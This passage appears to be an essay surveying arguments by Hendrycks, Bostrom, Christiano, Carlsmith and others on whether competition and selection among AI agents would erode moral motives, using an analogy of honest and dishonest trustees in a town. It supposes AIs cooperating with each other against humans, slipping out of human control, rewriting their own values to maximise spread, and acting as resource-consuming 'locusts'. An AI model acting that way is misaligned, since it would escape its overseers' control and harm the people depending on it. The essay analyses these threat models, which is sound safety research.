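Humans became cooperative partly through reciprocity and kinship, but Hendrycks expects these to lead AIs to cooperate with one another and not with us. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and AIs that far surpassed us might have as little to gain from cooperating with us. As for kinship, we are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Groups made up only of AIs would also outcompete groups that included humans, unless the humans contributed something.

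The argument about reciprocity is convincing only if humans no longer control the agents and have little to offer them. As long as people own the computers and decide which agents to run, an agent's success depends on pleasing them, however little they contribute to its work. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken that control, because companies that insist on checking every decision will lose to companies that don't.

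### If reason could make agents moral

Perhaps wiser agents will be more moral. Peter Singer has argued that humans gradually extended their concern from the family to the tribe and then to strangers, and some people expect AIs to go further. Hendrycks thinks this hope rests on three premises:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
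3. AIs that know about morality will base their decisions on it and not on other considerations.

This resembles Häggström's "Tall Order", with the added premise that the moral truth is good for us. Hendrycks gives some reasons to doubt that premise. A machine that followed Kant might never lie to people or kill them, yet do nothing to make their lives go well. Machines might also design a fair society by imagining that they didn't know what place they would have in it, but leave humans out of the exercise, as humans leave out cows.

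He doubts the third premise because humans' selfish motives often outweigh their moral ones, and the same might be true of AIs. His own theory provides a better reason. If the first AI trustees all act on the moral truth, but some are slightly less strict than others, selection can weaken their moral motive as it did in the town whose records burned down. The premise could then be true of the first agents but false of their successors, even if all of them had the same moral knowledge.

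Hendrycks takes this reasoning to its limit with what he calls *fitness convergence*. If AIs can edit their own code, some may make themselves value their own spread directly. Agents that care about anything else, such as beauty or friendship, will lose influence to them until only fitness maximisers have any.

It isn't clear why an agent that cared about beauty would make this edit, since the result would be a disaster by its present aims. Fitness maximisers would have to come from accidents, from careless designers, or from agents that already wanted little else. But if even a few appeared, Hendrycks's argument would apply. That argument also assumes that an agent can't fully imitate a fitness maximiser while caring about something else.

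### Bostrom's outsourcers

Nearly twenty years before Hendrycks, Bostrom (2004) made a similar argument about our descendants in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined people who had copied their minds into computers and could hire specialist modules to do arithmetic, or even make decisions, better than they could themselves. Keeping these abilities would become a hobby, and the economy would slowly fill with efficient systems in which nobody was conscious. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery, because humour, love and games no longer help anyone compete.

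Bostrom calls the agents who keep such things *eudaemonic*, and says they could lose either by dying out or by surviving as an ever smaller part of the whole. Suppose honest and dishonest trustees start with equal wealth, which grows at 2% a year for the honest and 3% for the dishonest. After 500 years the honest trustees are about 20,000 times richer but hold less than 1% of the town's wealth. An heir whose property is somewhere in the town will then almost certainly not get it back, even though nobody has harmed the honest trustees.

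Bostrom wanted to undermine the belief that we can trust evolution to improve things because it produced us, not to predict either scenario. Humans are also a poor guide to which motives would survive long-run competition, because our motives don't fit our circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and very few men do. Minds that could copy themselves in moments might quickly lose the freedom to have motives that don't maximize reproduction.

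Bostrom's examples concern consciousness and enjoyment, and a conscience may be more likely to survive than a hobby because other people will pay for it. He expects professional auditors to replace showy displays, much as lenders now look at bank statements rather than designer suits. Auditors who could inspect a mind directly would make dancing less useful as a signal but honesty easier to prove. They would not help people who can't hire an auditor, such as the heirs.

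### Competing now and doing good later

In some games, the second player provably has no winning strategy, because the first player could have used it herself. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this idea to competition over the future in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano 2019). Roughly, the assumption is that a plan for shaping the long run can be turned into a plan for acquiring influence that serves other aims equally well. If so, an agent that wants happy people can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximiser does and differ only in how it spends them.

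Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) quotes an earlier essay in which Christiano concluded that evolution doesn't favour self-interest at all. Anyone who cares about the future, whatever their motive, has reason to survive, acquire resources and resist being overrun. Compassionate agents may have lost out in the past because they helped others straight away, while those who liked power pursued it. An altruist who plans ahead can build up resources first and help others later.

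Christiano and Hendrycks could both be right, because Hendrycks is concerned with conduct and Christiano with aims. By Hendrycks's definition, an altruist who spends a thousand years gathering power is behaving selfishly. Fitness convergence, by contrast, implies that altruistic aims disappear too.

Suppose a moral trustee wants heirs everywhere to have what belongs to them, and he competes with the spreader, who wants only to pass on his habits to as many apprentices as possible. To match the spreader, he must keep every untraceable deposit, use the money to expand, and repay people later. A deposit worth 2 to him, invested at 5% a year, grows to a little over 4 in fifteen years, so he can then send the heirs the 4 that the property was worth to them.

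If he cares only about how much heirs receive in the end, this may be a good plan. It isn't an option for a trustee who thinks keeping the deposit is wrong whatever he does with the money, or for one who cares about these particular heirs, who may be dead in fifteen years. The plan suits agents whose aims lie entirely in the future and who accept no limits on how they achieve them.

Waiting also doesn't help the trustee unless competition has ended or weakened by the time he repays. Otherwise he gives up 4 in the fifteenth year instead of 2 in the first, and ends up about as far behind the spreader, who never repays, as if he had repaid in the first year.

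Until he repays, a trustee who keeps deposits but intends to return them later acts just like one who never will, so selection affects both in the same way. It neither removes his good intention nor preserves it. His apprentices learn to keep deposits by watching him, and they may not learn why he does it. Trustees who repay early fall behind, so those who stay in business are the ones most willing to delay repayment.

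### Races that everyone regrets, and agents that don't regret them

In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set aside the slowness of human workers, by imagining that AIs do all the work and human values only direct it, and the difficulty of getting AIs to pursue the goals we give them. He thought good values might still be at a disadvantage, and he distinguished two reasons that people often confuse.

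Competition can leave everyone worse off. Two countries may build huge arsenals though both would prefer smaller ones, or rival civilisations may waste most of the resources in space by racing to claim them. In such cases everyone has a reason to agree to stop. For example, two trustees who each spend 3 coins a year on advertising that only cancels out the other's would both sign a contract to end it. Such agreements are hard to enforce, but Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make many possible.

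The other reason is that the strategy-stealing assumption may be false. Some rivals have advantages that an agent with good values can't copy without giving up those values.

| Advantage of a rival | How it might appear in the town |
|---|---|
| It has no moral constraints | He keeps deposits that an honest trustee returns |
| It will use harmful methods | He works his apprentices until they collapse |
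| It has nobody to protect | He spends nothing on the old and sick |
| It doesn't mind if its successors' values change | He hires apprentices without checking their characters |
| It is less reflective or cautious | He never asks whose money he is holding |
| Its values are easier to spread | He teaches a creed that flatters whoever hears it |

Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent like a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a galaxy would let an agent reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximiser would agree to a ban on this because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but a locust would refuse because it has no other use for the galaxy.

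The spreader is nearly a small locust. He might sign the contract about advertising, since he could spend the savings on apprentices, but he would never accept a limit on apprentices. So even some locusts would help end races that waste what they want. Carlsmith conceded to a questioner that his example was a little unfair, since it features an agent that wants the very thing others hope to prevent. Real rivals may have constraints and dependants of their own. But Carlsmith also thinks there is a steady pressure towards locusts, because an agent gains an advantage by coming to value growth or power for its own sake.

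A questioner suggested that markets reward goodness, since companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve people in proportion to what they can pay. The heirs pay the trustee nothing, so by this reasoning markets would not reward the trustee for serving them.

One commenter thought it about 80% likely that defence would be easier than attack in space, because an attacker would have to send far more resources over great distances than a defender would need to hold its position. On that estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value on average. In the town, easy defence would mean that safes are nearly impossible to break. An honest trustee could then stop racing and keep what he has, though he could lose out on whatever is still unclaimed. The same commenter also gave the counterargument that the most productive structures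 in space may be easy targets, and thought a small group might be able to destroy everything.

Carlsmith also warned against assuming that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts that build spaceships must be intelligent, and intelligence may bring consciousness. Cooperation among equals might survive too, because it is useful. He was much less hopeful that kindness to the weak would survive. Tomasik likewise expects cooperation among powerful agents to last but doubts that compassion for the powerless will.

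### Patience as an advantage

Competition might reward some good motives directly. In the essay that Tomasik quotes, Christiano argues that selection favours patience, because investors who can wait end up richer and people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. Eventually, the most powerful agents would be those whose predecessors cared about the distant future.

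Suppose money in a town earns 5% a year. Most trustees spend four fifths of what their money earns, so their wealth grows by 1% a year. A few patient ones spend one fifth, so their wealth grows by 4%. If the patient trustees begin with 1% of the town's wealth, they will own half of it after about 157 years, without robbing or persuading anyone.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay adds a reason to expect altruists to be patient. Someone who cares impartially about other people can help more of them by saving now, while someone who mainly wants to enjoy his money has less reason to wait. They think this is a real but limited reason for optimism, because selection favors patience rather than altruism itself. A trustee saving for a statue of himself grows rich at the same rate as one saving for the poor. Tomasik points out that egoists may also become patient if they expect to live for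 billions of years, and that governments and rich families already plan strategically. He expects the balance between egoists and altruists to stay roughly as it is among today's elites.

If patient altruists did win out, that would not show they were right. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that it could be correct to care less about the distant future, in which case selection would favour people who had made a moral error. Patient altruists' share of wealth also takes time to grow, and the most important decisions may come before it does. If the town shares out all its unclaimed land in year ten, the patient trustees will have only about 1.3% of its wealth to bid with.

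Patience can also conflict with acting on moral motives. A trustee who postpones repaying the heirs grows richer faster than one who repays them at once, just as a saver grows richer faster than a spender. Selection would then favour people who sincerely care about the good but keep putting off acting on it.

### Ending competition

Bostrom saw only two ways to protect eudaemonic agents. People could prevent their competitors from arising, or they could change what competition rewards, for example by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidising complete minds. He thought the first was hopeless on its own, because some people alive today would give up leisure and copy themselves without limit. The second would work only if nobody could escape it, because a country that taxed its most efficient agents would fall behind countries that didn't, and it might abandon the policy once it foresaw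 this.

Bostrom therefore concluded that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. This might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that enforced itself.

Bostrom's argument applies to motives that put a whole group at a disadvantage, such as honesty towards foreigners or concern for animals. Good government at home cannot make those motives competitive, so only an agreement that covers all the rivals can protect them. The conclusion is too strong for ordinary honesty, because a town that enforces the return of deposits can do well against its neighbours even after paying its inspectors.

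Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion about locusts, though less firmly. He thought the world might have to forbid the creation of some kinds of agent and limit expansion, reproduction, military power or even technical progress. He compared this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. He warned that people usually imagine the version of central control they would like best, but might get tyranny, stagnation or incompetence. He still thought the best futures would probably need a good deal of central control. Bostrom also warned that a singleton could become a permanent, global, oppressive regime.

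Control might also fail to stop selection, because officials compete for posts in any government and the people who rise may be those who care most about rising. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the opposite failure, in which no one can control the outcome, so evolutionary forces decide the future even though nearly everyone holds the same moral view. Ending competition, like any other easing of selection pressure, can't create a moral motive. If agents without moral motives were in control when competition ended, the people who depend on them would be no better off.

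### What exact copying would change

These arguments make different demands on competition, and they respond differently to the possibility that agents could copy their values exactly.

| Argument | How long competition must last | Effect of exact copying |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with weak constraints spread | Until scrupulous agents are gone or unimportant | Stops new unscrupulous agents from arising by mistake, but lets existing ones multiply |
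| All values give way to fitness | Long enough for fitness maximisers to arise and win | Blocks it unless some agents value fitness from the start |
| Patient values win | Long enough for savings to grow | Helps the patient keep their aims, good or bad |
| Good agents compete now and act later | It must end or weaken before they act | Keeps the postponed aim alive |

If every trustee in the town were an exact copy of one honest trustee, there would be no differences for selection to act on, and they could go on returning deposits forever at any cost they could afford. But if even one in a hundred were a copy of a ruthless trustee who aimed to spread copies of himself, exact copying would preserve his ruthlessness as well as the others' honesty, and his copies would take over. With exact copying, the outcome therefore depends heavily on the original mixture of values.

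Bostrom thought advanced agents could make copying errors negligible by checking each copy before running it. But identical copies have different experiences, acquire new abilities and join new groups, any of which might change their values. He suggested an agent could leave behind a trusted copy with the power to reverse changes it would not have approved of. Preventing all such changes would take a society that forbade experiment, which he considered undesirable in itself.

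Checking successors may also slow an agent down. Suppose a careful trustee takes six years to train an apprentice and always produces an honest one. A hasty trustee takes three years, and half of his apprentices turn out dishonest and go on to train only dishonest ones. If everyone in each line keeps training at the same rate, after thirty years the careful trustee's line has 32 members, all honest. The hasty trustee's line has 1,024 members, of whom about 58 are honest. The hasty line therefore has more honest members than the careful one, though most of its members are dishonest.

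Advanced agents might be able to check their successors' values with so little time and effort that rushing would gain them nothing. This is plausible when an agent makes a plain copy of itself, but less so when the successor has a completely new design or is much more capable than the agent checking it. A competitor that didn't care what its successors valued could try such designs first.

Exact copying suits some moral motives better than others. A trustee who wants deposits returned can copy that wish into his successors and check that they still have it. A trustee who wants to do whatever is right has to let his successors change their minds about what that is. If one of them starts keeping deposits, the trustee may be unable to tell from the outside whether that successor has learned more about what is right or has stopped caring about it.
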